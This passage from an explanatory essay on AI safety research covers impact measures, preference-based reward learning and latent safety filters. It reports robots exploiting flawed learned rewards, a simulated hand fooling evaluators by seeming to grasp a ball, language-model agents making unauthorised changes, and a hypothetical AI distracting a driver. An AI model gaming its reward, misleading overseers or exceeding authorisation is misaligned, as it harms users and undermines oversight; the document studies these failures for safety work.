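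Suppose the room's robot has two auxiliary rewards. The first gives one point for each step the vase is intact, and the second gives one point for each step the robot is at B. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking from A to C through the vase cuts the value of the first reward from 10 to 1 and leaves the value of the second at 8.1, for an average change of 4.5. Stepping to B doesn't change the first value and raises the second from 8.1 to 9, for an average change of 0.45. The second leg of the detour adds another 0.45. Any λ above about 0.25 makes the detour the better route.

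If the designer had picked only the reward for being at B, breaking the vase would score 0 and each leg of the detour would score 0.9. The penalty would then push the robot towards the vase. The same can happen with any number of auxiliary rewards if they all depend only on the robot's position. The three-group description from the last section allows only rewards of this kind.

Designers who don't want to pick goals by hand can generate them at random, but the state description still affects the result. Suppose each auxiliary reward gives every described state a random number of points between 0 and 1. A very patient robot's attainable value per step is then roughly the highest number among the states it can reach, which averages k/(k + 1) for k states. With six states, the break lowers this average from 6/7 to 3/4, a drop of 0.107. Recording the shards reduces the drop to 0.003, because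 the robot can still reach thirty broken states, and one of them almost always has nearly as high a reward. Recording the stands increases the drop to 0.221. Random goals are as sensitive to the number of described states as relative reachability is.

### Could any measure ignore the description?

An ideal measure would give the break the same score in all five rows of the table. To see whether one could exist, it helps to separate four levels of description, each computed from the one before:

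1. Microstates are complete physical configurations, down to the quarks.
2. Observations are what the agent's sensors deliver, such as pixels.
3. A state representation sorts observations into groups, called macrostates.
4. Features split each macrostate into separate properties, such as the colour of the vase and its place.

Impact measures are calculated from macrostates. A measure is representation-invariant if it gives the same score however someone sorts observations into macrostates. One way to sort them is to put them all into a single macrostate. No action can then change the macrostate, so every action has an impact of zero. A representation-invariant measure must therefore give every action a score of zero under any sorting, including breaking the vase and burning down the house.

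The requirement has to be weaker to be useful. The measure could instead be required to agree only across descriptions that are compatible with the true reward, which captures everything people care about in the situation. In a compatible description, two microstates with different true rewards never share a macrostate. The coarsest compatible description groups together all microstates with the same true reward.

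Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what colour it is. The coarsest description then has one macrostate for "vase" and another for "no vase". An auxiliary reward for having a vase carries over to a finer description that separates green vases from blue ones. Both kinds get the same reward, so the AUP score stays the same. But a reward defined on the finer description does not always carry over to the coarser one. A random reward function there may reward green vases and not blue ones, and AUP would then penalise repainting a vase, even though people don't care about its colour.

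Relative reachability needs an adjustment first, because splitting a macrostate changes the number of states in its average. The adjustment allows a target to be a set of macrostates, so "a green or a blue vase" can count as one target. In the room, grouping the ten shard arrangements into one target for each place reduces the 33 states to six targets and returns the score to 0.5. With this adjustment, both measures are invariant if and only if they are defined on the coarsest description compatible with the true reward.

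This makes the six-state description the correct one if the owner cares about the robot's place and the vase but not about the shards. It also makes the measure depend on the true reward, and designers turned to impact measures so that they wouldn't have to write that reward down. They would need to know only which states people value differently, not by how much, but that knowledge doesn't settle how to weight the differences. If the owner cares even slightly which pattern is in the sand tray, the coarsest description that separates states people value differently keeps all ten patterns, and the penalty for shutting the lid is again nearly twice the penalty for breaking the vase.

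Grouping states by present reward alone can also merge states that differ in whether the vase is broken. If an intact vase adds exactly one point of reward per step, then A with an intact vase and B with a broken one both give a reward of 1 and may be merged. Bisimulation separates them because it also requires merged states to have equal futures.

Ordinary sensors may not draw the right distinctions by themselves. A household robot can't perceive individual air molecules, so it merges states that differ only in where the molecules are, and people don't mind. But it may also merge a room full of clean air with a room full of poisonous gas.

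### Turner's case against world state

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a 2019 forum post, Alexander Turner, who introduced AUP with colleagues, argues that researchers were wrong from the start to measure impact by comparing states of the world, because people judge impact by how big a deal a change is to them. For Turner, an event has impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. Losing your keys or failing an important exam can therefore matter a great deal even though it barely changes any object, while jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would matter to no one even though it would alter the universe enormously.

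A commenter on the post describes how this could produce an abstraction. A pile of money fifty steps away is within reach whether it lies to the left or to the right, so people group those states together. Money on the moon and money on Alpha Centauri are both out of reach, so moving it from one to the other changes nothing for anyone on Earth. The grouping depends on what people can obtain, not on physical distance.

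Turner's theory still rules out putting everything into a single state, but it allows any other description provided "it lets you represent what you care about". For the vase's owner, the three-group description of the room fails this test. The other four in the table pass because the theory evaluates the break by the owner's actual goals, and the owner loses a vase however many arrangements of shards the description lists. The AUP algorithm uses auxiliary rewards that somebody has to choose or generate, so its score for the break can change from one description to another.

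Another commenter objects that an AI could then judge an action's impact only if it understood human values and the ontology people use. Without that understanding, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Designers would therefore need progress on value learning, the project of getting machines to infer what people want. The commenter doubts that the theory would add any safety once they had made that progress.

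One answer in the discussion is that an impact measure can tolerate more error than a goal the AI optimises. Optimising a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals in a penalty might do little damage. Turner answers that the theory is a description of how people judge impact, not a guide to what to build, and that the most promising approach needs no value learning. AUP is meant to stop an AI from gaining so much power that people can no longer get what they want.

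This answer is more convincing for catastrophes than for vases. An agent that seizes control of a country's power supply changes its ability to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty should reflect it even if the auxiliary rewards are chosen at random. Breaking a vase affects only goals that involve the vase, so the penalty is zero if none of the auxiliary rewards involves it.

Another objection is that people can have mistaken beliefs. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and an AI could preserve their expected satisfaction by convincing them that the ghosts are happy. Turner adds the example of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. The realisation would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protects that estimate has a reason to distract the driver. Turner accepts that the formal definitions are not ready to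 be used as an explicit objective.

### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Some worlds contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward.

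The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. The researchers shrank the images, converted them to grayscale, and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them. In the main experiment, the autoencoder compressed each image into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different states, and another 3.9 million learning the task under the AUP penalty.

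They compared AUP with two other penalties. One used a random combination of pixel values as the auxiliary reward, with no autoencoder. The other counted the cells that differed from the start of the game. The table gives AUP's side effects as a share of those of PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward | Random combination | Counting changed cells |
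|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | higher than PPO's | no fewer side effects than an unpenalised agent | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal to PPO's | no fewer side effects than PPO | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower than PPO's | slightly worse than AUP on both | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
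| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% of PPO's side effects | usually no reward at all |

Counting changed cells works well in the first three tasks, where almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In the fourth, yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, and the agent wandered erratically under this measure. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so changes that would happen anyway largely cancel out. It also penalizes the agent only slightly for moving a crate that it can move back.

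The result is some evidence that a safety method doesn't need a detailed description of the state. A single number compressed from an image cut side effects substantially in three of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of many different rewards, so almost any one of them can act as a warning. If they are right, a coarse description works in SafeLife because value there is strongly correlated across goals. That correlation may not hold for a vase in a living room.

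The researchers also varied the size of the autoencoder's output between 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. In most settings, larger outputs came with more side effects, and the extra detail made the auxiliary rewards harder to learn. When every game took place in a new world, though, an output of 16 numbers showed promise for reducing side effects without losing reward. With a single number, the reward fell as the number of worlds grew, and the researchers suggest that one number can't represent so many worlds. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one gave poor results, which surprised them because more rewards had helped in earlier small-scale tests. Every version of AUP they tried still had fewer side effects than PPO.

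The side-effect score uses its own state abstraction, which counts only green cells. It compares where they are at the end of the game with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that wedges a crate into a corner or wipes out a yellow pattern still gets a perfect score of zero if the green cells are undisturbed. The test is fair because the designers stipulated that green patterns are what people care about. The percentages therefore measure how well a penalty defined without reference to green cells protects them.

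### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but changes where the scores come from. The agent estimates the value of its actions in imagined situations. It compares each action with doing nothing for one step, as Krakovna and colleagues do, and penalises only negative effects.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the auxiliary rewards. In their place they put any set of overseers that can give an action a number, such as small language models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. They also adjust the strength of the penalty during use:

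λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η is a step size. With both set to 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. Over a long run, this keeps the average loss at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which human annotators have marked 13 kinds of ethical violation, including killing, deception, stealing and vandalism. A language model played the game while five weaker models oversaw it, and a separate call to the stronger model counted violations in the 13 categories. With a target of 10 per cent, the violation rate in one game fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent and the average reward from 54 to 49. In a second game, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 per cent and reward from 435 to about 332.

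In a separate grid world, Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP at a fixed penalty strength. Eight species live on the grid and become more numerous in summer, and the agent does harm by entering an occupied cell. Both methods used the same eight auxiliary rewards, one per species. Fixed AUP earned a total reward of 62 and the adjustable version earned 70, at nearly equal violation rates of 22.5 and 22.9 per cent. Adjusting λ therefore helps with choosing the penalty's strength. The test doesn't show whether either method would protect a ninth species that the designers had left out of the auxiliary rewards.

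The guarantee has the same limit, because it assumes that every action other than the baseline gets a penalty above zero. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action gains more than B in usefulness over the baseline, then a λ of B/κ is enough to rule out all harmful actions. With B = 10, this λ is 2 when κ is 5 and 100 when κ is 0.1. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly like the baseline, κ is 0 and no λ is enough. The loss also has to count the harm. An action that does damage outside the 13 categories has a loss of 0, so λ then falls and the agent becomes slightly less cautious.

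Other recent tests measure side effects without trying to prevent them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) examines coding agents that finish a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way, which it calls "harmful success". *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers office work, with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised and count any other change as collateral damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, so forwarding either counts as damage.

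Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs overall. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8 per cent, or 4.1 per cent without the ambiguous tasks. Task success alone would not have distinguished DeepSeek V3.2 from GPT-5.4. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

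*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether agents stay within their authorisation, which it explicitly distinguishes from harm, so an unrequested but useful comment on a ticket counts as damage. The record of each change includes the tool, the type of action, the object, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the organisation can see the result. It does not include the wording of messages, so an insulting reply to the right customer has the same effect on the damage count as a polite one.

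## A feeding robot whose reward model lacked a feature

People can tell an insulting email from a polite one at a glance, even if a count of side effects is the same for both. Designers can use this ability by showing people pairs of behaviours, asking which is better, and training a program, called a reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model then scores new behaviour in people's place. Developers also train chatbots this way, and the method contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Nobody has to list harms in advance, but the reward model receives each behaviour as a description and can score only what that description contains.

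### Learning a reward from comparisons

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The reward model gives each step a number, and the trajectory's total r is the sum of those numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, converts two totals into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a total of 2 and B has a total of 3, the model predicts that people choose B 73 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 and 103 give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

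If A and B have the same description, their totals are equal and the predicted probability stays at 0.5, even if a hundred people all choose B.

### Three simulated robots

In 2022, Tien, He and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoon carrying pieces of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot has to repeatedly scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. A revised version appeared in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

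Each task came with a reward function written by its developers, which the researchers treated as the true reward. They took a robot already trained on that reward and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to get attempts that ranged from expert to very poor. In each pair of attempts, they labeled the one with the higher true reward as better. The largest dataset compared every pair among 324 attempts, for a total of 52,326 preferences. Except where the researchers added noise on purpose, every label was correct, so labeling errors can't explain the failures.

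In the first version of the study, one robot trained on a learned reward still spilled the food in front of the person, and another hovered over the arm without scratching it. Under the learned rewards, these robots consistently earned higher totals than robots trained on the true reward.

In Reacher, the reward model gave a slight positive weight to joint speed, which is not part of the true reward. Joint speed can vary so widely that the robot could earn far more learned reward by spinning than by reaching for the target. Removing irrelevant features like this one generally improved results.

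Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching for a different reason. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last touch and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to work this out, but 52,326 comparisons were not enough for it to learn how. The original description distinguished scratching from hovering but had no category for a scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single feature, "scratched", that did the calculation.

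### What the hidden food features did

The true reward in Feeding depends on the distance from the spoon to the mouth, the size of the robot's movements, where the food ends up, and the person's comfort. By default, the simulation outputs 25 numbers covering the position and orientation of the spoon and of the person's head, the gap between spoon and mouth, the robot's joint angles, and the force of the spoon on the person. These numbers leave out how many pieces of food are in the mouth, how many are on the floor, how many have hit the person, and how fast the food is moving when it reaches the mouth. They also leave out the spoon's previous position and the total force the robot exerts on the person.

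Tien and colleagues trained one reward model with these missing features added and another without them. The robot trained on the first had a success rate of 0.973, compared with 0.040 for the robot trained on the second. The second robot had learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but not to keep the food on it.

The problem was that the reward model lacked these features, not that the robot couldn't observe them. The researchers trained a third robot on the true reward while hiding the same features from the robot itself, and it succeeded at a rate of 0.990. The simulator could count the food when it calculated the reward, so the robot could learn to feed properly from the rewards without seeing the food.

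The default description merges some good feeding with bad, since two attempts with identical spoon movements get the same score even if food falls off in one of them. But it includes the spoon's orientation, and holding a spoon level usually keeps food on it, so this merging may not fully explain the robot's failure. Tien and colleagues point out that some reward defined only on the observable features would have produced good feeding. The reward model did not learn such a reward from the preferences, and instead gave too much weight to features that happened to correlate with success, including a joint angle irrelevant to the true reward.

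The paper's main table gives a success rate of 0.603 for Feeding, and the paper doesn't explain why this is lower than 0.973. Both reward models apparently received all the relevant features, so the most likely reason is network size. The main experiment seems to have used the default network, with layers of 128 and 64 units, while one of the statistics reported for the 0.973 model matches the value listed for a network with three layers of 256 units. Feeding was also the only task in which larger networks steadily improved results on the large dataset. If that is right, 0.603 is the success rate with a small network and all the relevant features, and the effect of hiding features is measured by comparing 0.973 with 0.040.

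### The signed distance, and why the tests looked fine

Even with every relevant feature available, a Feeding reward model could still score distance incorrectly. The description gives the gap between spoon and mouth as three signed numbers, one for each direction in space. The true reward penalises the length of the gap, which is smallest at the mouth. The learned reward put its weight on one of the signed numbers, so the score kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, and some robots ended up reaching behind the person's head.

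Suppose d is the spoon's position along that direction, in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and positions behind it negative. The true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front of the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Near the mouth | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −10 | −10 | +10 |

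The two rewards agree on every comparison among the first three rows. If 995 of 1,000 test pairs stay in front of the mouth, the learned reward is 99.5 per cent accurate even if it gets the other five wrong. Tien and colleagues found accuracy of that order in some of their settings. The test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs. Training a robot to maximise the learned reward pushes it towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even outside that mixture, where the score may be wrong.

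The score used the difference between the front of the mouth and the back of the head the wrong way round. The description included that difference, so no information was missing. Deleting irrelevant features couldn't fix this failure either, because the gap between spoon and mouth is relevant.

Other results also suggest that test accuracy was a poor guide to how well the robot would perform. When the researchers added realistic errors to the preferences, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse robots than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985. They also used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a robot. Over the kind of behaviour in the training data, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect preferences (0.165). Over the behaviour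 of the trained robots, the reward learned from noisy preferences was farther from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130).

The missing food features showed up in advance as a larger EPIC distance. On the training behaviour, the reward model without those features was 0.684 from the true reward, compared with 0.165 for the complete model. But calculating EPIC requires the true reward, and outside a simulation nobody has that in a form a computer can use, which is why people collect preferences.

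### When optimising the rest makes things worse

The feeding robot neglected the food because its reward model had no feature that counted it. A robot may also have reason to sacrifice something its reward omits if doing so frees resources for what the reward includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must happen.

They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values, and give the robot a proxy reward that depends on fewer than L of them. Their main assumptions are:

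- More of any attribute always raises the person's utility, and more of any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources for something in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

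A second theorem gives the condition under which a low value for an omitted attribute is a disaster. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If so, then for any proxy of this kind and any u, the robot will eventually drive utility to u or below, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds only when the condition is met.

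Suppose a robot feeds someone with speed x and gentleness y, each on a scale where 0 is mediocre and negative values are bad. The two are limited by x + y ≤ 4. The person's utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The robot's proxy for this utility is x alone.

| Speed (the proxy) | Gentleness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
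| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

At first there are spare resources, and the robot makes the person better off. From the second row on, the robot gives up one unit of gentleness for each unit of speed it gains. The second row is the best possible state, but the proxy keeps rising at the same rate after it. The robot stops at a utility of −64 if the minimum gentleness is −6, and at −1,024 if the minimum is −10.

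If gentleness couldn't fall below 0, the robot would stop in the third row, where the person is still slightly better off than at the start. If utility were instead 2x + y, a unit of speed would always be worth two units of gentleness, and the person would gain from every exchange. The compactness condition would then fail, because the robot could keep trading gentleness for speed forever without reaching a state the person dislikes.

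Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility eventually falls whichever two of the four go into the proxy.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the feeding experiment, because a learned reward need not rise with every feature it uses, and the robot did not clearly gain anything by spilling food. The theorem does give a reason to expect worse results from stronger optimisation if the omitted attribute competes with the ones in the proxy.

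Holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents the damage. In the example, a robot that keeps gentleness at 2 stops in the second row, which is the best possible state. Impact measures aim to hold such attributes fixed, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of them.

The other proposed solution is for a person to watch the robot and update the proxy regularly. A robot that wastes resources can do unlimited damage between updates, so in the worst case the person's best choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can put in the proxy whatever they currently care about most relative to the resources it takes. Utility then rises as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough and some attributes matter more than others at the margin. But to know when to change the proxy, the person has to see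 the state of the world, including the attributes the proxy omits.

### What the evaluator believes

Evaluators often can't see everything that happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, and people rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to motivate a theory of feedback from mistaken evaluators. It proposes treating the feedback as a judgment of what the person believes happened. The good score for the hand then counts as evidence that people value grasping.

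The theory gives the evaluator an ontology, a function λ that maps each trajectory ξ to a list of numbers for how strongly each feature is present. The person values feature i at Rᵢ per unit, so the true value of a trajectory is

G(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ) × Rᵢ

The evaluator may be unable to calculate λ. They receive an observation o, such as a video, and form beliefs ε(o) about the strength of each feature. Their score is

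F(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ

For simplicity, the main theory assumes that people can give numerical scores directly, and an appendix covers choices between pairs.

Suppose an evaluator watches clips of a feeding robot in which the floor is out of shot. The evaluator cares about two features, valuing each portion of food delivered at 10 and each portion spilled at −3.

| Clip | What happened (delivered, spilled) | What the evaluator believes | Score |
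|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 17 |

The first two clips show that a delivered portion is worth 10. They contain no evidence about spilling, because the evaluator believed that nothing was spilled in either. Values of −3, 0 and +3 for spilled food all fit both scores. The true value of the second clip is 4, but a program that learned 0 would value it at 10, and one that learned +3 would value it at 16 and train the robot to spill. If the evaluator never suspected a spill, a thousand more clips with the floor out of shot would not rule out any of the three values.

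Lang and Forré call what remains open the ambiguity and give a formula for it:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E maps the feature values R to the evaluator's scores, and ker(E) is the set of changes to R that leave every score the same. V is the set of values that prior knowledge allows, and Λ maps feature values to trajectory values. With the first two clips, ker(E) contains every change to the value of spilling, so the estimated value of a trajectory can be wrong by any multiple of the amount spilled.

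The paper's example is a programmer who reviews code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. If the programmer misses a vulnerability in one piece of code, the scores are consistent with a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities. The ambiguity disappears if the programmer also reviews another piece of code and spots its vulnerability.

In the feeding example, a clip showing the floor would serve the same purpose. So would the third clip, in which the robot delivered two portions and spilled nothing, but the evaluator thought they saw a spill and gave a score of 17. A program given the evaluator's belief can solve 2 × 10 + R = 17 to find that a spilled portion is worth −3. A program that attributes the score to what actually happened would value a delivered portion at 8.5, which contradicts the first clip.

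The general condition is that any change to R that leaves the scores the same must also leave the value of every possible trajectory the same. This holds whenever the true features of each possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the features in each observation. Weighted sums of the beliefs (1, 0) and (2, 1) can produce any pair of numbers, so the first and third clips determine both values. Prior knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. If a designer already knows that people mind a spilled portion three tenths as much as they value a delivered one, the first clip alone is enough. If the robot can never spill anything, the value of spilling stays unknown but doesn't affect the value of any possible trajectory.

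### Translating between ontologies

This requires the designer to know which features the evaluator uses and what the evaluator believed about each clip. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic, so they ask when a different model of the evaluator can replace the true one. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the true one allows. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the designer can use it to recover what the evaluator values without learning the evaluator's ontology.

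One way to guarantee covering is to find a linear translation, in which each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the covering model's features. The same translation must also turn the covering model's account of the evaluator's beliefs into their actual beliefs.

Suppose the covering model records food on the floor and food in the person's lap separately. The evaluator thinks only of spilled food, which is the sum of the two, so the translation exists. But the finer description can add ambiguity. If the evaluator sees spills in the lap but never on the floor, the scores determine the value of a lap spill but not of a floor spill. Under the evaluator's own ontology, both kinds of spill share one value, which the lap spills would have been enough to determine. In general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Here the designer can remove the extra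 ambiguity by requiring both kinds of spill to have the same value.

Lang and Forré use such a requirement in a small example. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a point each time it presses a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the model allows any reward for pressing, the reward remains ambiguous, because a bonus in one state and an equal penalty in its mirror image cancel out in the evaluator's expectations. Requiring mirrored states to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity.

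A translation can combine features but can't supply a missing one, and a linear translation can fail even when the features contain the necessary information. For example, the signed distance from spoon to mouth is 10 when the spoon is in front of the mouth and −10 when it is behind, but the person cares about the unsigned distance, which is 10 in both cases. No single weight turns both 10 and −10 into 10. A neural network can easily calculate the unsigned distance, but the preferences in the Feeding experiment provided little training signal for learning it.

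Lang and Forré suggest building covering models in practice by using large pretrained models for both the ontology and the evaluator's beliefs. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which convert a language model's internal numbers linearly into features people can interpret. They offer this as a preliminary idea for later experiments and give no evidence that real models meet the theory's conditions for success.

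### Better features and better questions

The simplest remedy for the feeding robot is to add the missing features to the reward model. In the first version of their study, Tien and colleagues also replaced the full description with a short list of hand-picked features matched to the true reward. A weighted sum of these features, trained on 2,000 preferences, gave a success rate of 99.7 per cent in Feeding and 90.7 per cent in Itch Scratching. It did less well in Reacher, probably because the list omitted the size of the robot's movements, which the true reward penalises. Adding the raw observations back to the hand-picked features made results worse, even though the reward model then had more information. A good description for learning from preferences therefore has to include the features that matter and little else, and somebody who already knows which features matter has to write it.

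Two more automatic remedies failed in the same experiments. One penalised the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data, using a network trained to tell the two apart. The robot exploited that network as well, and the results got worse. The other collected fresh preferences during training, using ten new trajectories from the latest version of the robot in each of 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the robot's true performance remained poor. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti report reducing such errors by choosing which comparisons to request. Their method uses the reward model's uncertainty and the transitivity of preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C).

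A more recent method asks about particular features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the observation that people who demonstrate a task to a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop and pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The method has three steps:

1. The robot sorts a list of candidate features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left underspecified and those that are irrelevant. It does this from the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance, a technique from the researchers' earlier work.
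2. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the underspecified ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
3. It shows the person pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair for how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty. Since most of the uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, the pairs tend to differ in those. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

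The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee near a laptop. They took the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them with the true reward. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method beat standard question selection by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, in a case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

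In simulation, explaining to people what to focus on had mixed effects. With one neglected feature, it helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. In a study with 12 human participants and ten questions per task, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they did better than their separate effects would predict. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation, though they did not significantly prefer having one. The robot in that study was told which features were underspecified, so the study didn't test how well it detects what the teaching missed. In simulation, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified discarded good information and had to recover it through questions.

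Merker and colleagues address weighting, in the sense used for the vase. Their robot already measures its distance from the person and has to learn how much that distance matters. The method starts from a fixed list of candidate features, so it can't detect that one is missing. A language model can generate candidates from a description of the task, and for feeding, these would very likely include the food. The robot would then need some way to detect where the food is.

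## A robot that heated wax and saw only colour images

Even a robot with a complete list of relevant features needs sensors that can measure them. Most robots rely on cameras, and a colour image is a poor guide to the temperature of a pan of wax. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm heat a pan of wax and tested whether a safety filter could stop the wax overheating. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's ordinary controller proposes and overrides any that would lead to harm.

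### How a latent safety filter works

Traditional filters need engineers to write down the robot's physics and the states it must avoid. That is feasible for keeping a car away from a wall, but very hard for spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the handwritten parts with learned ones. Their latent safety filter has four components:

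1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ for any action a.
2. A classifier ℓ, trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives a negative number if z is a failure and a positive one if it is not.
3. A value function V finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, including those where nothing has gone wrong yet.
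4. A fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. It takes over when the proposed action would bring V down to about zero.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

V(z) is the worst safety score the robot will get from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Later gains can't make up for a bad moment, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards.

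Suppose ℓ is 72 minus the wax's temperature in degrees. On the hotplate the wax warms by 2 degrees a step, and after a lift it warms by 2 more before it cools. At 71 degrees on the hotplate it is still safe, with ℓ = 1, but it will reach 73 even if the robot lifts the pan at once, so V = −1. At 69 degrees, lifting leads to a peak of 71, while waiting leads to 71 on the hotplate, where V = −1, so the filter has to lift the pan at 69.

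This works if the latent state records the temperature. The fallback policy, ℓ and V all take z as input, so if the encoder merges wax at 65 degrees with wax at 71, all three treat them the same. Nakamura and colleagues accept that even a perfectly computed filter would only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The method can work well when the cameras do show the danger. Their filter cut safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a base controller trained by imitation.

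### The vehicle that avoided looking burnt

Kim and colleagues first isolated the problem in a simulation. A vehicle heats up inside a circular hot area and cools down outside it, and it counts as unsafe whenever its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In infrared images, a hotter vehicle looks brighter. Colour images don't show its heat while it is in the hot area, but if it has overheated, they show it as burnt once it leaves, even after it has cooled.

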